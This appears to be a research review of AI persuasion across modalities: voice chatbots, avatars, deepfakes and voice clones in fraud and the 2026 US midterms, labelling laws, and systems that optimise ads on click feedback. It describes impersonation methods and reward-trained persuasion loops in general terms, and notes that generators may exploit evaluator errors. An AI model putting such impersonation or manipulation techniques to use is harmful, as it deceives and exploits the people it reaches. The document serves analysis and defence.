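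This is evidence that GPT-5 can persuade by voice, but it isn't a fair comparison of voice with text. The people who spoke could also read a transcript on the screen. The researchers also recruited some groups at different times and advise caution in comparing them.

The median spoken session took 12 minutes and 13 seconds, compared with 9 minutes and 16 seconds for typed sessions. Slower conversations may cover fewer arguments, but this may matter little if most persuasion happens in the first few exchanges. When Moore and colleagues traced how beliefs changed during conversations, about half of the participants barely changed theirs. The rest shifted a good deal early on and then moved partway back.

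People also say different things when they speak than when they type. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. Students who spoke used more words, repeated themselves more and explored a wider range of ideas than those who typed. The study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. But an AI system responds to what people say, so if they say different things aloud, they will also get different arguments back. This makes the two formats hard to compare, because researchers can't keep the words identical across live conversations as they can with a recording and its transcript.

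One solution is to accept this and measure the total effect of the format, including any changes in what both sides say. Hamada and Gu recommend this for experiments with avatars, and the same reasoning applies to voice. The total effect may also be more useful for marketing, because a company that replaces its chatbot with a telephone agent gets different conversations as well as a voice. Marketing experiments comparing voice agents with text agents have had mixed results, possibly because the quality of the synthetic voice matters so much.

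So none of these political experiments shows how much more or less persuasive the same AI system is when it speaks instead of writing. OpenAI compared AI with humans, Frantzi and colleagues compared positions, and the telephone experiment compared two kinds of voice. Research on well-being and on how people feel about their own future compares voice with text more cleanly.

### Weeks of talking

People seem to bring more personal matters to a talking chatbot. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from October and November 2024 to detect emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Most cues appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

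A human-sounding voice may draw out emotion, but users also choose when to talk and when to type, and few would dictate a spreadsheet formula. The older voice mode, which read out written replies, had slightly more emotional cues than the speech-to-speech mode, which could convey more through tone. This suggests that the quality of the voice was not the main cause. Phang and colleagues think users may not yet have been used to the newer mode.

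Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT in text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice for four weeks in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They assigned the format at random to separate the effect of the voice from people's own choices. Participants had 31,857 conversations, a little more than one per person per day, with roughly ten messages in each.

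In the current version of the paper, the format had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising with real people or emotional dependence on the chatbot. Outcomes differed most clearly with how much people chose to use the chatbot, and those who used it more did worse in every format. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence and socialised less. But these people weren't assigned to use the chatbot heavily, and they may have turned to it because they were lonely. Participants who were lonely at the start also tended to do worse.

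The first version of the paper, from March 2025, suggested that voice made people less lonely than text did, at least until they used the chatbot heavily. Phang and colleagues also linked voice to better well-being after adjusting for how long people used it. But if voice affects how long people keep talking, voice users and text users who spent the same time with the chatbot may be different kinds of people, and the comparison loses the benefit of random assignment. The later finding of no significant effect is safer to rely on.

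The trial did not measure whether people adopted the chatbot's opinions. Emotional dependence could lead people to do so, as with the AI companion that Beth Barnes imagined. Phang and colleagues surveyed 4,076 ChatGPT users, and only a minority regarded ChatGPT as a friend, even among the heaviest users of its voice mode. But a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so an average across all users could hide strong attachment in a few.

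Regular contact with an AI is not enough on its own to persuade people. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports that people's views hardly changed when a chatbot covertly promoted a political position to them over eight weeks. A single open conversation, by contrast, moved people by 0.36 standard deviations towards a position they had initially opposed. One explanation the researchers consider is that the covert chatbot rarely got into a persuasive conversation. The experiment did not test voice, but a talking assistant would face the same obstacle, because people mostly ask assistants about things other than politics.

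### What a visible face adds

Adding a face makes a voice seem to belong to someone. Companies already sell talking avatars to people who want companionship. Hamada and Gu mention the animated characters that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025 and a desktop hologram that the hardware maker Razer announced in January 2026. They point out that studies of people's attachment to AI companions don't isolate the effect of giving the companion a body.

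Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Future You*, compared text, voice and a talking avatar. They recruited 92 US adults aged 18 to 40 and had most of them talk for about seven minutes with an AI version of themselves 30 years older. Anthropic's Claude 4 generated the older self's memories from a questionnaire about the participant's life and hopes. These participants were split into three groups, and all of them saw an artificially aged portrait of their own face. One group exchanged typed messages with the older self, another heard it speak in a clone of their own voice, and the third also saw its face and lips move. A control group talked with a neutral voice paired with a still, neutral face.

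The researchers measured how connected people felt to their future selves, which can affect real decisions. In earlier work that Albrecht and colleagues cite, bank customers who saw aged avatars of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account. The table shows how much higher each group scored than the control group on the questionnaire's scale, after adjusting for starting scores.

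| Outcome | Text | Voice | Avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection to the future self | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| How vividly people imagined that self | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.08 |
| How positively people saw that self | 0.79 | 0.99 | Not significant |

All three formats scored higher than the control on overall connection, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that how compelling the conversation feels matters more than its format, and that designers can choose text when it is cheaper.

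The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. With 23 people in each group, it would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. In the large experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, video's advantage over text in changing opinions was about 0.1 standard deviations, and detecting a difference that small would take roughly 1,600 people per format. The data can rule out a very large advantage for the avatar, but not one the size of video's. The text and voice groups also saw the aged portrait, so the avatar added only movement, and the comparison can't show what a face adds to a conversation without any picture.

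Participants who found the older self more persuasive also felt more connected to it afterwards. Albrecht and colleagues treat this as a sign that the quality of the conversation causes the effect. The causation could also run the other way, because people who notice that they have changed may credit the system.

The format did seem to affect what people talked about. Career matters made up 52.6% of the text conversations, while existential questions, such as the meaning of life, made up 31.1% of the voice conversations and 26.0% of the avatar ones. In the ChatGPT data, people may have chosen voice because they already wanted to discuss something personal. In this study the researchers assigned the format at random, so that explanation doesn't apply, but the groups were small enough that the difference could be due to chance. If speaking does lead people towards more personal subjects, spoken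 conversations could influence decisions that would never have come up in typed ones.

A realistic face can also put people off, because faces that look almost human often cause discomfort and distrust, an effect known as the uncanny valley. Albrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which avatars with the participant's own face seemed much more uncanny than avatars with a stranger's face or a voice alone. That might be why the avatar group did not see their future selves significantly more positively than the control group did, but the differences between formats were too small to tell. Most persuaders could avoid this problem by using a stranger's face. People also trust a system less when a realistic face comes with an unconvincing voice, or the reverse.

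Hamada and Gu built a free-standing avatar called Deskmate to measure the effect of a face separately from that of the voice. It moves an animated mouth in time with the sound of a commercial voice service, such as ChatGPT's, without changing the service. Researchers can randomly assign people to see the moving avatar, a still one or none. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested whether the avatar changes anyone's behaviour. An experiment would need 1,600 people per format to detect a small effect, which would be fairly practical because participants can use Deskmate on their own computers.

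## Faked recordings and impersonation

A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not, and it usually works only if viewers don't know it is fake. A voice clone, which is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, can deceive people in the same way over the telephone. Unlike an openly artificial face, such as an avatar on a companion app, these fakes can seem to be evidence that something happened, and they can exploit the trust that people already have in someone they know.

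### Evidence and familiarity

Take the clip in which the mayor seems to admit that the road charge will pay for new council offices. How far it should change the resident's mind depends on how much more likely it is to exist if the mayor said this than if the mayor did not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts it this way:

odds after the clip = odds before × P(clip | said it) / P(clip | did not say it)

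Suppose she first thought there was a 5% chance that the mayor had such a plan and would admit it, which is odds of 1 to 19. When fakes were expensive, such a clip might have been 50 times as likely to turn up if the admission was real as if it wasn't. Her odds would then rise to 50 to 19, or about 72%. If anyone can make the clip for a dollar, the ratio might be only 2, and her odds would rise only to 2 to 19, or about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show how cheap fakes can do harm in two ways. If she still uses the old ratio, she will believe fakes. Using the new one will make her harder to fool, but a genuine recording will then do little to convince her.

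If a caller uses a clone of her sister's voice to ask her to sign the petition against the charge, she may sign for her sister's sake, even though the call gives her no evidence about the mayor or the buses.

Neither effect comes from video or sound being more persuasive in itself, an advantage Wittenberg and colleagues found to be small. A written message could also exploit a sister's name if the resident had no reason to doubt who sent it. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024) reports that fake video was no better at deceiving people than other kinds of fake news, although video generators have improved greatly since then.

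In a Utah Valley University study described in KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*, people rated deepfakes as at least as credible as real videos, and the deepfakes were about as persuasive. The advantage of a deepfake may therefore be only that its maker can choose what the recording contains, while an honest campaign has to wait for its opponent to say something damaging.

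### How well people spot synthetic faces, voices and videos

Researchers usually test detection by showing people a mix of real and synthetic items and asking which are which. Someone who guesses will be right half the time.

| Synthetic items | Share that people recognised as synthetic | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, typical viewers | 31% | 50% |
| Faces, typical viewers after brief training | 51% | 50% |
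| Voice clones, Barrington and colleagues | about 60% | 50% |
| Voice clones, Lavan and colleagues | 42% | 50% |
| Synthetic voices of no particular person | 59% | 50% |

The face results come from *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025). A score of 31% is far below chance and means people took most of the generated faces for photographs. Even super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, caught only 41%. About five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hairlines or the wrong number of teeth, raised typical viewers to chance and super-recognisers to 64%. This training may stop working, because developers can fix those flaws.

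Accuracy on fakes alone can mislead, since someone who calls everything fake would score 100%. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also measured how people judged real voices. Listeners took 62% of the real recordings for human, but also 58% of the clones. They were therefore right about 42% of the clones, and their average accuracy across the two was 52%, hardly better than guessing. Listeners did better with synthetic voices that didn't copy anyone.

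Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) also found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners judged a clone and a recording of the person it copied to be the same person about 80% of the time. This result matters more for impersonation than the detection score, because the resident won't normally ask herself whether a caller is synthetic, but she will notice if the caller doesn't sound like her sister.

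The best summary for video is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024), which combined results from 56 papers. It found that people detected fake videos with an average accuracy of 57%, with a margin of error that included the 50% expected by chance. Most of the videos came from systems much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so people would probably do worse today.

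People in detection tests are told to look for fakes, which makes the task easier than in daily life, but they lack the context that could help them judge a clip. Outside the laboratory, the resident can ask who posted the clip of the mayor, whether any newspaper has reported it and whether the mayor denies it. As visible flaws disappear, checks like these matter more than looking or listening closely.

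### A fraud by video call

In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in London. The employee suspected fraud but then joined a video call with fake versions of the chief financial officer and several other colleagues; no one else on the call was real. The fakes looked and sounded right, and the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

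The fraudsters could succeed without a good argument if the employee recognised a superior, and the other familiar faces seemed to confirm that the meeting was real. The video call removed a doubt that the written message had raised. Hong Kong police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the footage in advance. If so, they couldn't have answered an unexpected question, as a live avatar with a cloned voice now could.

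One case shows what is possible, but not how often it happens. It also suggests a simple defence, which is to hang up and ring the person back on a number already known to be theirs, because the impersonator controls only the original call.

Voice clones can also reach many people at once. Before New Hampshire's primary in January 2024, 20,000 residents received an automated call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden encouraged them not to vote, according to WashU. A stranger giving the same advice would have had little authority with Biden's supporters. The number of calls doesn't show how many people stayed home because of them.

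### When people know that a video is fake

A deepfake video can influence even people who believe a warning that it is fake. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. Many of those warned still relied on the confession when judging whether the person was guilty, including some who believed the warning.

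This is odd, because a fake confession is no evidence of guilt. People may remember the face and the words better than the warning, or the video may change how they feel about the person. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Walker (2026), *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that viewers who see a public figure do something bad "might still have negative emotions about them as a result", even if they recognise the footage as synthetic. That would also explain why participants in *Beyond Credibility* thought worse of a politician after a deepfake they doubted.

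A label that says only who or what wrote a message is a weaker kind of warning. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages*, describes an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues with 1,601 US residents. Each participant read a short text on one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. AI had written all the texts, but the researchers randomly told participants that the author was an expert AI model or a human expert, or told them nothing. The texts moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the text was, or whether they would share it. 92% said they believed the labels, so people weren't simply ignoring them.

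That result doesn't show that labels are useless on deepfakes. An argument for paying athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, but a recording of a confession is worthless as evidence if nobody confessed. The label also called the model an expert, which may have reassured readers who would otherwise have trusted it less. The researchers chose policies on which people were fairly open to persuasion, and collected their data in 2024, when fewer people had much experience with AI.

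AI labels on political videos seem to have some effect. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a test by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, which added AI disclaimers to a mixture of real and fake videos. Viewers who noticed the disclaimer became more distrustful and generally less receptive to the message. Similarly, commercial advertisements that disclosed AI got fewer clicks. However, a disclaimer that also makes people distrust real videos doesn't help them tell real from fake.

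In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), the researcher Scott Brennen says that labels on political ads hurt candidates who used AI, but only slightly, in part because so many viewers missed the labels. Viewers who did react thought less of candidates from their own party or no party, but not necessarily of candidates from the opposing party, perhaps because they already thought badly of those candidates. A label may therefore reduce a candidate's support among friendly voters while doing little to protect the opponent shown in the fake.

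### The 2026 US midterms

American campaigns used these techniques on a large scale in 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted adverts made at least partly with AI. It published its first count in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, and updated it on 4 September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) reported the project's October count in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

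| Count | AI-made adverts | Spending | Adverts without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | about $20 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% |
| To 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million | more than 70% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put spending on AI-generated adverts at more than 3,000 times that of 2024, when Wesleyan had found less than $50,000. Republican candidates and groups paid for most of the adverts in every count, including 90% in Deck's. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that Republican voters are more likely to react neutrally or favourably to AI because their party's leaders support the industry.

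The spending figures cover the cost of showing the adverts, which is far higher than the cost of generating them. They also include any advert that the researchers knew had used AI, even if the AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake, so the amount spent on deepfakes was smaller. But the project calls its figures an undercount, because it can't always tell when an advert has used AI.

The 70% share without a disclaimer is probably an underestimate too. The researchers found adverts through news reports, their own viewing and searches for disclaimers, which made adverts that admit to using AI easier to find.

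### The deepfakes of James Talarico

The best-documented target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. Adverts about him mixed real and invented material in different proportions. In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee showed a synthetic Talarico reading aloud posts he had written years earlier. He also appeared to add "So true. So true," The Express Tribune (2026) reported. The words "AI-generated" appeared in small type in the lower right-hand corner.

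In June, a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity posted six adverts over several days. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*, compared them with what Talarico had said. In one, he wore a dress and sang about "changing the gender of all your offspring", although he had said he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. In another, he rolled out a welcome mat at the border for a group of armed men. He had said the border should have a giant welcome mat and a lock on the door, but the advert left out the lock. Most of the adverts also ran on Facebook, where they appeared on screens about 1.4 million times.

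Around Labor Day, Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released a more realistic advert in which a synthetic Talarico talks about God and biological sex.

Walker found that the monologue combined remarks Talarico had really made, sometimes without their context, and changed some of the wording. Rogelberg called it fabricated. Both descriptions are fair, since Talarico never gave a speech made up of these altered quotations. He responded that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race".

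An "AI-generated" label would be accurate on all of these adverts, but it wouldn't show that Talarico wrote the posts, said roughly half of the sentence about the border and never sang the song. Voters would need to know which words were his to judge the adverts.

### Did the adverts change any votes?

In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral impact of the adverts was still unknown. The spending totals published since then can't settle the matter because they don't measure how voters reacted.

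Any judgement that the adverts failed to sway voters has to rest on weak evidence: election results, opinion polls and the impressions of campaign workers. Most sponsors were Republican, so their candidates' results also reflect the president's popularity, the economy and everything else the party did. Political advertising can realistically produce a shift of less than one point, which is well within a typical poll's margin of error of about three. AI adverts could therefore have worked as well as ordinary ones without the effect showing up in polls or results. For the same reasons, a victory by a candidate who used deepfakes wouldn't show that the deepfakes helped.

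An experiment could do much better, and the March advert would suit one because the posts were real. Researchers could randomly assign voters to read the posts or watch the synthetic Talarico read them, then compare how the two groups feel about him. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, suspects that the deepfake would do worse than the text. She told Axios that Paxton might have been better off "just letting the quotes speak for themselves", because voters in both parties distrust AI. The consultants' study of disclaimers supports her view, but the experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky suggest that a fake can do damage even when viewers recognise it as fake.

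Tuquero notes that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation during the 2024 election, when people who wanted to mislead voters mostly relied on older methods, such as staged or misdescribed pictures. But this finding is about how much AI they used, and they used far more of it in 2026.

### Duties to label synthetic media

The United States has no federal law that requires a disclaimer on AI-made political adverts. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on them, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Most of these laws require a visible or audible label, and Colorado and Washington also require one in the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it. Texas bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, but the adverts from March and June came out months before that period.

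The European Union has a broader rule, Article 50 of its AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026. Companies that build generators must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect, although an amendment gave them extra time for generators already on the market. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. If the work is obviously artistic, satirical or fictional, they can disclose this in a way that doesn't spoil it.

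The Act's definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one. It covers lifelike images, audio or video of existing people, objects, places or events that would falsely seem authentic, so a convincing fake picture of a packed town square could count even if nobody in it was recognisable. The duty doesn't depend on an election or an intention to deceive, so it would also cover harmless uses. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* mentions a Californian candidate with laryngitis who openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters.

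Hidden marks can help identify AI-generated content after it has been posted. When Texas governor Greg Abbott posted a picture in June of what looked like a female Talarico, a check with Google's Gemini showed that Google's own AI had generated or edited most or all of it. But someone has to run the check, and it works only on content from companies that add the mark. The AI Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and a labelling duty won't deter a fraudster who is willing to steal $25 million. The law is therefore likely to affect campaigns, advertisers and media companies much more than impersonators.

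### Doubt about genuine recordings

Faked recordings also lead people to stop believing real ones, and labels can't prevent that. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he considers this a greater danger than people being duped, because it lets someone caught on a genuine recording dismiss it as a deepfake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend. Ridout worries more broadly that voters will conclude they can't know what to believe and so believe nothing.

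In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Labarre and Christoffersen (2026) analyzed two surveys of US adults, with 1,003 and 1,059 respondents, from during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both, people who said they more often saw campaign material they suspected was synthetic had less confidence in the election results.

This is only a correlation. Seeing fakes might make people doubt elections, but people who already think elections are rigged might also be quicker to suspect that a video is fake, or something else, such as general distrust of institutions, could cause both. The surveys also measured what people believed they had seen. Wesleyan found almost no spending on AI adverts in 2024, so although other synthetic material circulated online, some respondents were probably suspicious of genuine footage.

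The evidence is better on whether politicians can benefit from such doubt. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five experiments in which more than 15,000 American adults learned about real political scandals and then saw different responses from the politician. When participants had only read about the scandal, falsely calling the story misinformation won back some support and worked better than apologising or staying silent. It was largely ineffective when they had seen the scandal on video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was cheap and widely available, so the same denial might work better now.

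## Systems that adjust to people's reactions

Anyone who makes an advertisement or a deepfake has to guess how people will react to it. An AI system can replace some of that guesswork by repeatedly producing something, measuring the reaction and adjusting. If opponents of the road charge show residents 50 different pictures and count the clicks, they can make the next 50 more like the ones that got the most clicks.

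Systems can adjust to people's reactions at two speeds. Over days or weeks, developers collect clicks, ratings or viewing times from many people and train a generator on them. Within one conversation, a system can adjust its next sentence to the person's tone of voice or facial expression. In both cases the system gets better at producing whatever its developers measure, which they call the reward signal. A system rewarded for clicks will learn to attract clicks, whether or not it changes anyone's mind.

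### A generator that learned from Instagram clicks

Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura built such a loop for an outdoor activities company that wanted landscape backgrounds for its Instagram advertisements. They describe it in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising* (*Marketing Science*, 2026).

Daviet and Nishimura (2026, *Online Appendix*) first taught the system what landscapes look like. They had a program label every pixel in 135,719 landscape photographs as sky, tree, water, mountain and so on. A model then learned to compress each layout into 48 numbers. Another 256 numbers described the style, so 304 numbers specified a complete picture. Similar numbers gave similar pictures, so the system could search for a good picture by adjusting the numbers.

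Two more networks made predictions from those numbers. One estimated how likely the company's managers were to accept a picture as suitable for the brand. The other estimated its click-through rate, on a scale from 0 to 10%:

predicted rate = 10% × σ(f(x) + s)

Here x stands for the picture's 304 numbers, f(x) is the network's score for the picture, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The term s adjusts for the period in which the picture ran. Without it, pictures that ran in a sunny week when everyone clicked more would have seemed better than they were.

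The researchers then had to decide which pictures to test. Testing only the current favourites would have taught them little about the alternatives, so they chose the batch that was likely to teach them most about where the best pictures lay. They kept 128 versions of each network, all trained on the same data but differing in which picture they ranked highest. For each possible batch, a program simulated the clicks that every version predicted from 4,000 impressions and calculated how much such results would change the estimate of which picture was best:

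information gain = Σ p_after(x) × log(p_after(x) / p_before(x))

In this formula, p(x) is the probability that picture x is the best one, before or after the results come in. The gain is zero if the results would leave these probabilities unchanged. Instagram users then saw the batch with the highest expected gain, and the versions that had predicted their clicks most accurately counted for more in the next round.

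After nine rounds, the search had narrowed to one family of layouts but still covered a wide range of styles. Managers were likely to accept only a few of the pictures with the highest predicted click-through rates, so optimizing for clicks alone would often have produced pictures the company didn't want.

INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) gives the results of the final comparison.

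| Source of the pictures | Mean click-through rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| System trained on clicks | 0.98% | 0.26 points |
| AI tuned only for aesthetics | 0.78% | 0.41 points |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 0.31 points |

The trained system got about 50% more clicks than the designer, or roughly three more per 1,000 impressions. It beat the designer's batch in 99.59% of the samples in the researchers' analysis, so chance variation in clicks probably doesn't explain the difference. But the study involved one company and one designer, and a different designer might have done better. The AI tuned for aesthetics is a more useful comparison, because it suggests that the gain came partly from learning from clicks and the managers' judgements, not just from using AI. Exner and colleagues' finding that ordinary AI pictures do about as well as human-made ones also supports this.

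Eighteen months later, the company used the system's pictures again without retraining it. The pictures had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. Their lead had shrunk from about 50% to 4%. Both rates were much higher than before, probably because the test took place in the booking season. People who are already planning a trip may click regardless of the background. The company's newer human designs may also have been better than its earlier ones.

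### The same loop on TikTok and shopping sites

Large platforms can run this loop on far more people. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that makes video ads for TikTok. The system generates 12 videos for a product, and TikTok shows them to users at random instead of letting its usual algorithm choose who sees which, so targeting can't distort the comparison between videos.

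Once the videos have at least 1,000 impressions each, the researchers pair the most clicked with the least clicked. They use a million such pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives every video a score, r. The scores of two videos, A and B, imply a probability that A will attract more clicks:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The reward model picked the winner in 60.85% of new pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Bu and colleagues think it did no better partly because it had no information about individual viewers. Chance is probably another reason. Suppose 12 equally good videos get 1,000 impressions each and 1% of viewers click. The videos will average about 10 clicks each, but the luckiest will typically get about 15 and the unluckiest about 5. Some of the pairs the model got wrong may therefore have been between equally good videos.

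Even a weak reward model can be useful over millions of impressions. In a live test, training the video system on this feedback raised its click-through rate by 2.72% and the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other goal by 2.63%. Together, these gains mean about 5.4% more purchases and other completed goals per impression.

In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the loop to existing product pictures on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. They used a model to describe more than 550,000 advertisements by 51 features, such as composition and wording, and found that 28 of these were associated with higher or lower click-through rates. A small model then learned to suggest edits, an image editor carried them out, and shoppers' clicks showed which suggestions to favour. In a week-long test with about 20 million impressions, the edited pictures got 6.86%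 more clicks than the originals.

Most of that gain was possible without the loop, however. When a general-purpose Gemini model suggested the edits instead, clicks rose by about 5.5%. Training on clicks let a small model beat a much more capable one, but only by 1.3 percentage points.

Two other experiments help show whether there is more to gain from pictures and video than from words. *Creative4U* (2025) tested a system that only chooses among existing pictures on the shopping site Taobao. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a ten-week test in which 34,849 advertisers got one of two AI writing tools, only one of which was trained using click-through rates.

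| What the system adjusted | Compared with | Rise in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos (Bu and colleagues) | The same system before it learned from feedback | 2.7% |
| JD.com pictures (Zhang and colleagues) | The original pictures | 6.9% |
| Choice of Taobao picture (*Creative4U*) | A simpler way of choosing | 1.3% to 2.4% |
| Facebook text | A tool trained to imitate good advertisements | 6.7% |

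These gains are relative, so if 1% of impressions lead to a click, a 6.9% rise means about seven more clicks per 10,000 impressions. The comparisons differ too much to rank the modalities, but text gained about as much as pictures and more than video, so there is no sign that the loop works better with richer media.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on refining chatbots already in public use, reports that letting users ask for generated images raised one measure of engagement by 1.7% over a text-only version in a seven-day test. A later version that sent images unprompted gained another 2.1%, although it had other improvements too. People apparently used the chatbot slightly more when it could send pictures, but the test did not measure whether it influenced them more.

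### When clicks and quality diverge

ByteDance also trained a second model on human judgements of quality, because a video with visual glitches or clickbait can still attract clicks. This model agreed with human raters on 69.5% of pairs of videos but predicted which video would get more clicks only 53.3% of the time. People's judgements of an advertisement's quality are therefore a poor guide to what they click on.

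Bu and colleagues also trained the video system on clicks and quality separately. The click-trained version beat the original system in 61.0% of comparisons scored for clicks but only 51.7% of those scored for quality. The quality-trained version won 50.8% and 60.2%, respectively. A version trained on a mixture of the two signals won 60.5% and 55.9%, so most of the conflict was avoidable. These scores came from the reward models, not people, but they show how much the result depends on what developers choose to reward.

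A political campaign would face a similar choice. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, so a system trained on either outcome might improve little on the other. The opponents of the road charge could reward their system for signatures, which are closer to what they want than clicks, but signatures are rarer, so the system would need many more impressions to learn from them. Learning from changed opinions would be slower still, because someone would have to survey the residents.

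### Pictures for one particular viewer

All these systems look for what works on average. *NextAds* (Xu and Feng, 2026) proposes generating a separate video for each viewer when the advertisement appears, then refining it as that viewer responds. This would require predicting how particular people react to particular pictures.

The largest dataset for this purpose comes from *PVP* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025). It has 28,454 pictures for 596 messages, such as "Do not smoke". About half the pictures came from the image generator DALL-E and the rest from Google's image search. They used nine strategies, such as showing the harm from ignoring the advice or how popular the behaviour is. The researchers asked 2,521 people in South Korea to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly each picture motivated them, and to fill in questionnaires about their personality and values.

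Pictures of unpleasant emotions that viewers might feel scored highest, averaging 5.83, while pictures of how badly others might think of the viewer averaged 3.73. The message seemed to matter even more, with pictures encouraging people to slow down near pedestrians averaging 8.19 and those encouraging squats averaging 1.70. But each message had only about four raters, so some of that gap may come from differences between the raters.

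Kim and colleagues used the ratings to train an evaluator, which predicts how a given person would rate a picture, and a generator, which writes descriptions of pictures. The evaluator scored these descriptions, but nobody tested the generator on people. The best generator averaged 4.77, compared with 4.45 for GPT-4o, a small difference given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.4.

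The evaluator's predictions were also weak, with a correlation of only 0.25 with people's actual ratings. Without any information about those people's psychology, the correlation was still 0.23. A generator that scores well with such an evaluator may only have learned to exploit its errors.

Park and Kim (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?*, found another weakness in using AI as the judge. They selected 562 picture-message pairs from the same dataset, choosing only pairs that all four raters had agreed on, and asked several AI models whether each picture was persuasive. The models rated too many pictures as persuasive, particularly when the picture showed the object the message was about, even though a picture of running shoes, for example, doesn't necessarily make anyone want to run.

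Park and Kim also checked whether personality and values changed which visual features people found persuasive. Only one of 220 combinations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This fits the large UK study of text conversations, in which tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But Park and Kim kept only pictures on which everyone agreed, so they discarded most of the cases in which personality could have made a difference.

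### AI-generated video feeds

Short-video platforms already measure how long people watch each video and use this to choose what to show next. With generated video, a platform could also use these measurements to make new videos similar to the ones people watched longest, without waiting for someone to film them.

AI-generated videos are common in feeds. The video-editing company Kapwing classed 59% of 10,742 TikTok videos shown to new accounts as AI-generated junk, three times the rate on YouTube Shorts (Constantin, 2026, *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*). New accounts have no viewing history, so the count doesn't show what TikTok would offer someone after weeks of use. It also doesn't show whether people like the videos.

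Feeds made up entirely of AI video have a mixed record. Meta launched one called Vibes in 2025, and Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's model can work when nearly everyone is a bot. OpenAI abandoned Sora, its social network for AI video, in March 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, writes that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes it as one of the projects OpenAI cut because they needed too many servers. Sora's failure is therefore evidence about how much computing power the service needed, rather than about how compelling its videos were.

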